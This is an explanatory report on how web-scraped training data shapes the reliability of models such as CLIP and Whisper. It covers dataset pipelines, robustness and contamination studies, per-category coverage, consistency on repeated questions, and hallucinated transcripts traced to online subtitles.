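# Reliability and oversight of models trained on large web-scraped datasets

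## What is a web-trained model, and what would make it reliable?

A web-trained model is an AI model that gets most of its training data from public web pages. Software gathers these pages automatically into a web-scraped dataset, which is too large for people to read in full. Most of today's language models, the systems behind chatbots, are web-trained, and so are many systems with a narrower job. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, matches images with descriptions, and its Whisper, released in 2022, turns speech into text. Coding models, which write and repair software, learn largely from code published online.

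Earlier systems mostly learned from examples that people had labelled by hand. ImageNet, long the standard collection for image recognition, has 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. Hand labelling is slow and expensive, so such collections are small compared with the web. Scraping removes this limit on size, but nobody has looked at most of the scraped examples.

### How a web-scraped dataset comes about

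Web-scraped training datasets usually start from Common Crawl, a US non-profit that has copied part of the web since 2008 and gives the copies away. It publishes a new crawl about once a month. The August 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*), and the whole archive holds more than 300 billion pages. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, which Common Crawl cites, found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of this archive.

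A crawl is a non-random sample of the web. Common Crawl's software prioritises addresses close to the core of the web's network of links, so well-connected sites are more likely to be included. Common Crawl says its crawler also obeys robots.txt, the file in which site owners tell crawlers which pages not to fetch. The crawler truncates very long files, at 1 mebibyte until March 2025 and at 5 mebibytes since then.

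The next step is to extract the text a reader would want from each stored page, which is an HTML file that also contains menus, advertisements and footers. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version of its pages, and some well-known datasets, such as C4 and Dolma, were built from that. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) recounts that more recent projects tend to run their own extraction software, which removes more of the clutter. Choosing an extraction method involves a trade-off between the amount of text kept, its cleanliness and the computing power required.

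Filtering and the removal of duplicates then shrink the collection drastically. The developers of Olmo 3, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, published the count at each step in *Olmo 3* (2025):

| Stage | Web documents remaining |
|---|---|
| Raw documents from 104 crawls | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based filtering, English only | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
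| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Used in training | 3.15 billion |

The filtering rules have to be crude. They drop pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that are too short or too long, pages with too many symbols or too much internal repetition, and pages that a language detector does not classify as English. There are many duplicates because crawlers return to the same sites. Only 0.7 billion of the 2.14 billion pages in the August 2026 crawl came from addresses new to Common Crawl. Deleting exact copies alone reduced another English dataset, *CuraWeb* (2026), from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

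Olmo 3's developers also gave each surviving document a quality score, which they used to decide what to leave out and what to repeat. A classifier, a small model trained to tell "good" text from ordinary web text, produced the score. Its examples of good text were chatbot conversations, instructions with their answers, and posts from a forum for simple explanations. A page can therefore score high because it resembles such writing, without anyone having checked whether it is correct.

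Pipelines of this kind differ in detail but largely share the same core design, according to *FLUX* (2026). For example, *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), with Common Crawl data up to October 2025 put through the same sequence of extraction, filtering and de-duplication. Datasets of this size are too large for a person to read. Spending just one second on each of the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's training data would take about 100 years without sleep.

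### Labels that already exist online

A language model can be trained on plain text alone. Training an image or speech model also requires descriptions of the pictures or transcripts of the speech, so developers look for images and recordings that are already paired with such text on the web.

For images, the usual label is alt-text, the short description in a page's code that a browser shows when a picture fails to load and that screen readers speak aloud. The German non-profit LAION used alt-text to build its best-known dataset, described in *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022). The team searched Common Crawl's files for images with alt-text, downloaded the images, and used OpenAI's CLIP to measure how well each picture matched its text. They discarded pairs below a fixed threshold, which cut about 50 billion images to just under 6 billion. Because this filter tended to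 remove pictures that CLIP could not connect with their captions, models later trained on the dataset had less chance to learn what CLIP had missed.

LAION distributes links and captions, and users fetch the pictures themselves. LAION (2024) released the current version after removing links to suspected illegal material. It contains 5,526,641,167 pairs and draws on crawls up to September 2022. The captions are often rough; a picture of a dog in the snow, for example, is captioned "sun snow dog". LAION's *Open by default* also lists a collection of 1.3 billion video links, gathered from Common Crawl by the same method.

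Radford, Kim and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of online audio that already had transcripts or subtitles, including 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). Many of the transcripts they found online were the output of older speech recognisers, so the team wrote rules to catch them. For example, a transcript that is entirely in capitals or never contains a comma is probably machine-made. After training a first model, they sorted the data sources by error rate and size and inspected the worst by hand. In projects like this, people typically read only the data that a program has singled out.

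Code comes with its own labels. Programmers generally record each change with a note on its purpose, and on public sites such as GitHub the change often appears with the bug report that prompted it and the tests that check the fix. Developers of coding models can use the bug report as the question and the change as the answer.

### What training optimises

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, its weights, so as to improve a score on the training data. For a language model the score measures prediction. At each point in a text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training tries to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

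loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t, given the tokens before it)

Here T is the number of tokens in the data and p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose that 70 of every 100 pages finish a certain sentence with a popular misconception and 30 finish it with the correct fact. The loss is then lowest if the model gives the misconception a probability of 70%. The formula does not account for whether a statement is true or how much depends on it. A phrase on a million different pages contributes a million terms to the sum, while a safety instruction that appears on one page contributes one.

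Accurate data would not remove the problem altogether. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a language model which fits its training text well must still produce some false statements, even if every training statement is true. Their argument compares writing with sorting. Take a mixture of valid and false statements, half of each, and use the model as a sorter by calling a statement valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The rate at which the model writes falsehoods is then at least

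2 × (its sorting error rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the data at that threshold. Birthdays show what this means. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term is tiny, and no pattern allows a model to work out a date that it has not learned. It sorts such statements badly and so must also write them badly. A related result concerns facts that occur only once: if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear a single time, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The theorem leaves a way out, since a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but such a model fits its training text very poorly. The result also applies to the model as it stands after this initial stage of training. Later stages can change how often it declines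 to answer.

CLIP is instead trained to work out which caption belongs to which image in a batch. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, used 400 million image-caption pairs from the web in batches of 32,768, so each batch had more than a billion possible pairings, of which 32,768 were correct. The model turns every image and every caption into a list of numbers, and training pulls the lists of true pairs together and pushes the rest apart. The model learns whatever helps it tell one caption from another. Details that people seldom mention in captions, such as the exact number of objects or a small sign of damage, help very little with this, even if they are all that a later user needs the model to recognize.

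Developers do correct for frequency to some extent. For CLIP's dataset, Radford and colleagues used 500,000 queries to search for image-text pairs and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query, to keep the most common subjects from crowding out the others. But the query list started from words that occur at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. Language models have the same difficulty. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) lists the over-representation of majority views and the scarcity of technical material and less-used languages among the persistent problems with web data.

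Whisper is a small example of a model learning a pattern that is common in its training data but unwanted in its output. The part that writes the text is a language model that also receives the audio. During development, it tended to add plausible but almost always wrong speaker names, because many online transcripts name the speaker even though a 30-second clip rarely reveals who it is. Radford and colleagues removed this behavior by briefly training the model on transcripts without speaker names.

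### Specialised and general models

A specialised model does one kind of task, such as recognising images or transcribing speech. A general model, such as a chatbot, accepts almost any request that a user can put into words. The distinction depends on the task, so a specialised model can still learn from very mixed data, as Whisper and CLIP did. CLIP is more flexible than older image classifiers, whose categories are fixed before training, because its users can write a new list of categories at any time. It is still specialised because it only scores how well images and texts match.

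Transcripts are easier to check than chatbot answers. A recording contains a more or less definite set of words, so an examiner can compare a transcript with a reference, whereas much of what people ask chatbots has no single right answer. After training on web data, chatbots are also trained to follow instructions, which makes it harder to trace a given error to the web data. The effects of web data are therefore easier to study in specialised models.

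### Five meanings of "reliable"

Reliability is how dependably a model does its task in use. People use the word for at least five properties, and a model can have some of them without the others.

The most familiar measure of reliability is average accuracy, the share of cases that a model gets right. Developers usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. How informative a score is depends on the tasks and the rule. For example, the standard measure for speech recognition counts differences between the model's transcript and a reference, so it penalises harmless differences in formatting along with real mistakes. A score is also less informative if the test questions were in the training data, a problem known as contamination.

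A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, a speech recogniser trained mostly on clear recordings may be used on a crackling phone line, or an image model whose training data ends in 2022 may be given a picture of a product from 2026. If the test cases come from the same source as the training data, a high score is weak evidence that the model will be accurate after such a shift.

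Average accuracy can also hide poor performance for a small group of users. If a speech recogniser is right 98% of the time for 95% of its users and 60% of the time for the other 5%, who speak with a less common accent, its average accuracy is 96.1%. Its accuracy on the worst-served group is 60%, which is the figure that matters to people in that group.

Consistency means getting the same result on repeated tries. Small error rates compound quickly. If a model has a 97% chance of being right on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of being right five times in a row is 0.97⁵, or about 86%. For 20 in a row, it is about 54%.

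In practice, however, errors are not independent. Every try uses the same weights, with the same gaps from the same training data, so a model that fails on a rare word or an unusual camera angle will probably fail on it again. In the extreme case, a model always succeeds on 97% of tasks and always fails on the other 3%. Its average accuracy is still 97%, but it gets five out of five on 97% of tasks, rather than the 86% expected with independent errors. If errors were independent, taking the majority answer from five runs would raise accuracy on a yes-or-no question from 97% to about 99.97%. This would not help with fixed errors, because five matching answers would be no more reliable than one.

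Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone does not distinguish these cases. They propose scoring consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of tries that succeed. The score is 0 when a model succeeds half the time and 1 when it always succeeds or always fails, so a high score is good only if accuracy is also high. Borrowing from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, they also measure robustness to changed conditions, predictability, and the severity of failures. They include severity because a badly formatted answer and a deleted database may each count as one error. They do not include a separate measure for the worst-served group.

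The remaining property is the ability to withhold an answer that is likely to be wrong. This requires a usable measure of confidence, so that about 80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence are right. Among specialised models, Whisper can output a marker meaning that a clip contains no speech, while CLIP, in its ordinary use as a classifier, picks the best match from the list it receives even if nothing on the list fits. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scoring makes the problem worse for language models. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. If a wrong answer instead lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded 75%.

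### Audit and oversight

Benchmarks compare models on tasks chosen in advance. An audit is a structured inspection of a dataset, a benchmark or a model to answer a stated question, such as whether a dataset contains private medical records. Audits depend on access to what is being inspected. Schuhmann and colleagues released LAION-5B partly so that outsiders could audit a dataset of this size, and they advised against using it in deployed systems without careful study of the resulting models. OpenAI published CLIP but not the 400 million image-text pairs used to train it, so outsiders can test the model but cannot inspect its training data.

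Oversight is broader. It is people's continuing ability to find faults in a model and to have them corrected or the model's use stopped. An audit can find faults, but someone must also have the power to act on them, and with web-trained models that power is often spread over several organisations. LAION, for example, could withdraw and clean its list of links, but it could not alter the models that other people had already trained on the old list.

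## Does training on web images make a vision system robust?

CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with descriptions, is the most closely studied vision system trained on web images. When it came out in 2021, it handled unfamiliar kinds of images much better than earlier image classifiers. Researchers have since trained copies of it on altered datasets to find out why, and the results suggest that most of the advantage comes from what the data contains. CLIP does well on kinds of images that are common on the web and much less well on others.

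### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, whose lists of numbers let training match the true pairs in each batch. For image i, training tries to make this quantity small:

loss(i) = −log [ exp(s(i, i)) ÷ Σ exp(s(i, j)) ]

Here s(i, j) measures how similar the numbers for image i are to those for caption j, and the sum runs over all captions in the batch. The loss is close to zero when an image is much more similar to its own caption than to any other. A second term compares each caption with all the images in the same way. Researchers call this a contrastive loss.

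To classify an image, CLIP encodes a sentence for each category on the user's list, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the category whose sentence is most similar to the image. Researchers often average over as many as 80 wordings per category so the result depends less on one phrase. This is called zero-shot classification because the user supplies no labelled example pictures. CLIP used none of ImageNet's labels, yet on ImageNet's own test it matched the original ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained with them.

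### The robustness claim of 2021

*CLIP*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, described the familiar problem that models often did well on benchmarks but badly elsewhere. Researchers had already built several test sets that show ImageNet's categories in other ways. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected by the original procedure. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-R contains art, patterns and other renditions. ObjectNet shows objects from odd angles and against random backgrounds, while ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies.

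Radford and colleagues compared a CLIP model with an ImageNet-trained classifier that had the same accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test. CLIP was more accurate by 6 percentage points on ImageNetV2, 35 on sketches, 40 on ObjectNet, 51 on ImageNet-R and 74 on ImageNet-A. The last gap is the hardest to interpret, because the photographs in ImageNet-A were chosen because a model of the same type as the ImageNet-trained classifier had misclassified them.

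The comparison used models of equal accuracy because a more accurate model usually does better on shifted tests too. Effective robustness extends this idea to models of any accuracy:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − β(accuracy on the ordinary test)

The function β is a line or curve fitted to the results of many ImageNet-trained models. It predicts a model's accuracy on the shifted test from its accuracy on the ordinary one. For example, most ImageNet-trained models lose about 12 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so one that scores 75% on ImageNet should score about 63% on ImageNetV2. CLIP models lose only about 6 points, so a CLIP model that scores 75% on ImageNet should score about 69% on ImageNetV2. That is 6 points above the prediction, so its effective robustness is 6 points. A model with an effective robustness of zero still loses accuracy under the shift,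 but no more than is usual for models with the same accuracy on the ordinary test.

### Which ingredient made the difference?

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five explanations for CLIP's effective robustness: the size of the training set, the source of the images, learning from language, the wording of the category sentences, and the contrastive loss.

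Earlier work had already ruled out dataset size as the source of effective robustness. Training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy on both the ordinary and the shifted test, but the two accuracies keep the same linear relationship, so the model's effective robustness does not change.

To isolate the effect of language, the team needed one set of images with both category labels and natural captions. Many of ImageNet's images came from the photo site Flickr, and the team recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. They trained one model on these images with the captions, as in CLIP, and another with the category labels. Both models fell on the same line, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

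Fang and colleagues then tried the reverse, removing most of the language from a dataset that does produce robust models. They started with an image encoder trained on 14.8 million captioned Flickr images without the captions. They then taught it ImageNet's categories using the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one category. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on the same collection with full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

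The experiments did not support the other two explanations either. Several contrastive methods produced little or no effective robustness when the training images came from ImageNet. In over a hundred experiments, changing the category sentences sometimes raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing a model's answers with random guesses has the same effect, because a random guesser does equally badly on both tests. This weakness in the measure is a reason to report accuracy alongside it.

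That left the source of the images as the main cause. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers train on varied pictures that nobody has sorted into categories. But Fang and colleagues did not establish which property of the source matters. Varied photographs might teach a model to recognise objects in any form, or the web data might contain so many sketches and paintings that the "shifted" tests differ little from CLIP's training data.

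### Near-copies and whole styles

The pictures in ImageNet-Sketch are unlike those in ImageNet's training set, but sketches are common on the web. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had near-copies in LAION-400M, a web-scraped dataset of about 400 million image-text pairs, while only 0.04% had near-copies in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M recognised up to 69% of the sketches with near-copies in that dataset, but only 35% of those with no similar image there.

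To remove the advantage, the team then used a CLIP model's image encoder to measure similarity and deleted every web image that was more similar to a test sketch than any picture in ImageNet's training set was. This cut 8.3 million of about 201 million training images. A new CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.2%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would have scored roughly 14%, so about 31 points of effective robustness remained. A similar experiment with ImageNet-R lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

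Near-copies therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's performance. However, Mayilvahanan and colleagues noted in 2023 that the procedure removed sketches of dogs that resembled the test sketches of dogs but left many sketches of other things. Removing every sketch would require software that could reliably recognise sketches.

Several of the same researchers built such software for their next study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). The team labelled 19,000 random images from a de-duplicated version of LAION-400M as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. Pictures with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, while drawings, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. The team then trained classifiers on 13,000 of these images and set them strictly enough that 98% of the images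 accepted into each group belonged there. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. The team also cleaned the test sets, several of which contained pictures of the wrong kind.

They then trained the same type of CLIP model on different mixtures of equal size and tested it on the cleaned sets:

| Training data (57 million images) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
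|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random images from the same web dataset | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images rose slightly. The random dataset also contained many ambiguous images, which could account for some of its lead, but the last row shows that adding renditions alone restores performance. The relative loss was stable for datasets from 4 million to 57 million images, so the researchers expect the same at larger scales, though OpenAI's CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. Some ability did carry over, since a score of 17.8% is far above chance, and models that had seen more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

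The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible because the two experiments removed different images. The 2023 experiment removed the closest matches to the test pictures, but its dataset still held about 11 million renditions, by the later study's count. A model could learn from sketches of cats and horses how line drawings relate to real animals, then use photographs of dogs to recognise a sketched dog. LAION-Natural, the 2024 dataset, contained almost no drawings. CLIP can therefore manage without near-copies of a test picture, but it does much worse without other pictures in the same style. Mayilvahanan and colleagues call the presence of a test's style in the training data "domain contamination", which a search for copied test images would not detect.

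### How many pictures does a concept need?

A picture can also be unusual because of its subject. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, occur in five image-text datasets. They counted a pair only if the caption named the concept and image-tagging software detected it in the picture. They then compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 models that generate images from text.

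Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of a concept's frequency:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of training images with the concept)

Each further gain of the same size therefore requires multiplying the number of images by the same factor. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose b is 5 percentage points and CLIP recognises a concept with 100 training images 40% of the time. It would need 1,000 images to reach 45%, 10,000 to reach 50% and a million to reach 60%.

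A larger scrape of the same kind does little to close the gap between common and rare concepts. If every concept became ten times as common, the illustrative formula would add 5 points to each, and a concept 1,000 times rarer than another would remain 15 points behind. Scraping elsewhere may not help much either, because concept frequencies in four of the datasets correlated strongly (0.63 to 0.97), even though the datasets ranged from 3 million to 400 million pairs and their makers had filtered them differently. More than two-thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the datasets. In 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the dataset, the image and caption had no concept in common.

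Models might do well on frequent concepts only because the training data contains more pictures like the test pictures. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues used the method from the 2023 study to remove the 50 million training images closest to the test sets. Accuracy dropped, but it still rose with concept frequency. The same relation held for models trained on 30 million artificial image-caption pairs with a different mix of concepts, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence. However, the trend describes averages over many concepts, and accuracy on a single concept can be well above or below it.

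The team also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models tested scored lower on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. Difficulty may also explain some of the gap, since similar bird species are hard to tell apart. The gap was smaller for larger models, so adding training images is not the only way to improve performance on rare concepts.

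### Shortcuts

Even a model that has seen a concept often can learn a shortcut, which means it relies on a cue that usually goes with the right answer in its training data and fails when the cue is absent or misleading. For example, a model that recognises animals largely by texture, such as fur, will have trouble with line drawings, which fits the results for LAION-Natural. Models can also rely on written words. Signs and packaging often name what a picture shows, so reading them helps a model match images with captions, but a label that says "dog" on a picture of a cat can then change its answer.

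*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on misleading labels, on ImageNet-A, and on generated pictures of ten kinds of animal in unusual circumstances, such as wearing clothes and stretching on a foggy day. CLIP models classified 38.25% of the generated pictures correctly. A search procedure had selected descriptions whose pictures fooled a classifier, so this figure does not estimate the models' everyday accuracy. Maps of the image regions that influenced CLIP's answers, along with other inspections of its image encoder, suggested that it relied on local texture and written text at the expense of the whole scene.

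The same tests included "robust" versions of CLIP, which developers had trained further to resist small, deliberate changes to an image's pixels. This training made them more vulnerable to other kinds of disturbance, and they did worse than ordinary CLIP on ImageNet-A (34.17%) and on photographs of objects with misleading labels attached (31.6%). SigLIP2, a newer model from Google, did best in nearly all the tests. Jia and colleagues suspect that its training data is part of the reason, but they did not test this.

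CLIP's handling of text has a similar weakness. The contrastive loss only requires the model to pick out an image's caption from the others in the batch. If a batch contains "a dog chasing a cat" but not "a cat chasing a dog", the model can do this without using word order. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (Tran and Rossetto, 2025) tested how slight changes in wording affected 190 search queries over about a million video frames. Shuffling the key words had less effect than leaving out descriptive words, which suggests that the models largely ignored word order. Synonyms and paraphrases changed the top results a great deal, and even adding a full stop changed them somewhat. A user who rephrases a category name can therefore get a different answer for the same picture.

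### The worst-served category

Differences between categories also cause problems for classifiers that express uncertainty by returning a list of possible answers, which gets longer when the model is unsure. Coverage is the share of pictures whose list includes the right answer. The operator uses pictures with known labels to choose a cut-off that gives, say, 90% coverage. Average coverage on new pictures from the same source should then be about 90%, but coverage in any single category is not guaranteed to be that high.

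Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, measured coverage for each category. On Stanford Cars, a benchmark with 196 types of car, CLIP's average coverage was 0.90, as intended, but its coverage for the worst-served type was 0.18, meaning that the list of possible answers omitted the right one for more than four in five pictures of that car. The lowest figure was 0.41 for OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on LAION's data, and 0.52 for Google's SigLIP.

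With so many categories and few pictures of each, some will do badly by chance. Sharma and Dutta therefore simulated a system with a true coverage of 0.90 for every type of car. Its worst category fell below 0.56 in only 2.5% of simulations, so chance cannot plausibly explain CLIP's 0.18. The other two models' worst categories were much closer to 0.56. CLIP is much worse at recognising some cars than others, and distribution shift cannot explain this either, because the pictures used to set the cut-off came from the same benchmark as the test pictures.

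Coverage was less reliable when the test images differed in kind from those used to set the cut-off. With a cut-off set on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested on ImageNet-Sketch, average coverage was still about 0.86 for all three models. But the worst category had a coverage of zero, and 10% to 12% of categories fell below 0.70, which almost none should do by chance. Results on photographs gave almost no indication of which categories would fail on sketches. Raising the target to 99.9% brought CLIP's worst category to only 0.31, and the lists then contained an average of 453 of the 1,000 categories. Setting separate cut-offs with labelled sketches of every category raised the worst coverage to 0.75, but this requires an operator who can label examples from the new setting.

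Larger models did not remove the problem. From the smallest to the largest CLIP model in the study, accuracy on sketches rose from 48% to 61%, but the share of categories below the floor fell only from 12% to 11%. This may be partly because the cut-off adapts to each model. A better model gets shorter lists, so some of its extra accuracy shortens the lists instead of covering difficult categories.

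### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

General chatbots now accept images, and the best have high average scores. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions meant to be easy for people. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. Of the 544 questions, 316 come with an image. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

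Every model answered every question six times, and the five best were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers also estimated how often a model would get a whole family right, with four tries at each of its four questions. On this measure the same five averaged 86%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

Mistakes cluster on certain questions, so a model with 97% accuracy gets all 16 tries right more often than the roughly 61% expected if errors were independent. Across the 18 models, questions that a model failed on all six tries accounted for roughly half of the shortfall in consistency, and variation between tries accounted for the rest. Asking a different model is not a complete safeguard. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant at least once, though they rarely failed the other three.

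The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had failed, so the scores probably understate the models' reliability on ordinary easy questions. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is lower than the best models' scores on single tries. The researchers did not ask anyone the same question more than once, so the results do not show whether people would be more consistent than the models.

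Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, chiefly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. An AI model classified the causes, and a second model attributed 72% to visual perception. More than half of the questions involve images, which explains some of this, but visual errors were also harder to fix. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. Extra reasoning helps little if the model has misread the picture. Web captions rarely give exact counts and positions, which may contribute to these errors, but the study did not examine training data.

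People and models also did worst on different kinds of tasks. In the larger pool from which the researchers chose the final questions, people did best on vision and worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks. On the final questions, the order was reversed for the models, which averaged 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks and 83% on vision. Someone who tests a model mainly on questions people find hard is therefore likely to miss many of its mistakes.

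## Why does a speech recogniser write sentences nobody said?

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, generates its output piece by piece instead of choosing from a list, as CLIP does when it classifies an image, so its mistakes can be whole sentences. It may transcribe background noise as "thank you for watching", and it sometimes adds an invented passage to an otherwise accurate transcript. Researchers call this hallucination.

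In other respects, Whisper benefited from web data much as CLIP did. Radford and colleagues compared it with a recogniser trained on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook readings. Both had an error rate of 2.7% on clean LibriSpeech recordings, but on other collections, including phone calls and meetings, Whisper made 55.2% fewer errors on average. Its accuracy in each language depends heavily on how much audio in that language came from the web. Across languages, the error rate halved for every 16-fold increase in training audio, and most languages had less than 1,000 hours.

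### How the decoder fills a silence

Whisper processes sound in pieces of 30 seconds. An encoder turns each piece into lists of numbers, and a decoder then writes the transcript one token at a time. The probability of a whole transcript is a product:

p(transcript | audio) = p(token 1 | audio) × p(token 2 | audio, token 1) × p(token 3 | audio, tokens 1 and 2) × …

The probability of each word depends on both the sound and the text so far. When speech is clear, the sound almost determines the next word. When it is muffled, the decoder relies more on which words usually follow one another. This is often useful, and Radford and colleagues encouraged it by including earlier parts of the transcript in some training examples. But when there is no speech, the sound rules out very little, so the most probable text is whatever often accompanied similar sounds in the training data. Once the decoder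 has written "thank you", "for watching" becomes more likely still.

When a segment contains no speech, the recogniser should write nothing. OpenAI trained Whisper on some segments of this kind, with a no-speech marker as the correct output, but the marker's probability proved unreliable by itself. OpenAI's software therefore discards a segment only if the marker's probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the written tokens is below −1, a typical probability of about 37% per token. A stock phrase can easily pass this filter. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) notes that Whisper often gives its invented text a high probability and the no-speech marker a low one.

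### Traces of online subtitles

Many of the invented phrases look like subtitles from the end of a video. *The Sound of Silence* (Healy, 2025) collects examples from Whisper's users. In Arabic, silence produced a credit to a translator, Nancy Qunqar. In German it produced a subtitling credit for the public broadcaster ZDF, dated 2017, and in Romanian a reminder to like and subscribe. The GDELT Project's *What OpenAI's Whisper Teaches Us About The Dependence Of The Large Models* reports that the first and third large versions of Whisper both added the kind of farewell common on YouTube to their transcripts of a 2011 Ethiopian television news broadcast, often repeating it for the last several minutes.

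Subtitles in the training data could plausibly cause these errors. A translator's credit typically appears after speech stops, so a training example may pair it with music or silence. The model then gets a better training score by writing the credit whenever it receives similar sound. The manual inspection of Whisper's worst data sources found many transcripts that were incomplete or misaligned with the audio, and similar ones may remain in uninspected sources.

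The evidence that Whisper learned some of these sentences from subtitles is strong but circumstantial. A dated credit for a particular broadcaster is hard to explain any other way. But OpenAI released the models and the code for running them without the training data, so outsiders cannot count how often such credits accompanied silence, or retrain Whisper without them. OpenAI's own work provides more direct evidence about another error, made-up speaker names, which disappeared after further training.

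OpenAI also traced a translation problem to faulty data. Whisper translated Welsh much worse than its supposed 9,000 hours of Welsh training audio would suggest. Most of that audio was English that language-detection software had misidentified as Welsh.

Subtitles may also explain some of what Whisper leaves out. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) points out that professional subtitles condense speech and change its tense. Whisper likewise tends to drop hesitations and repeated words. In *CrisperWhisper*, Wagner, Thallinger and Zusag (2024) further trained a version of Whisper on word-for-word transcripts, and its error rate on recorded meetings fell from 16.82% to 9.72%. Most users don't need a record of hesitations, but clinicians use them to assess speech disorders.

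### How often it happens, and to whom

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured invented text in Whisper's transcripts of recorded interviews with 437 people. Some had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the rest were a control group. The recordings came from a restricted research archive, so OpenAI, which developed Whisper, is unlikely to have trained it on them. The team cut the recordings into 13,140 clips of about one sentence each and ran every clip through Whisper in April and May 2023.

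Invented passages usually changed from one run to the next, while correctly transcribed words stayed the same. The team therefore looked for clips whose two transcripts differed and contained more words than the human transcript, and checked them by hand. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first run added an instruction about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added one about dipping sticks in egg wash.

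The search found invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed any invented text that was identical in both runs. Of the 312 affected transcripts, 38% contained something the team classed as harmful. Violence, sexual content or stereotypes appeared in 19%, false names, relationships or health conditions in 13%, and false authority, such as a video presenter's sign-off or a made-up web address, in 8%. In one case, a sentence about a boy taking an umbrella continued with a claim that he had killed people.

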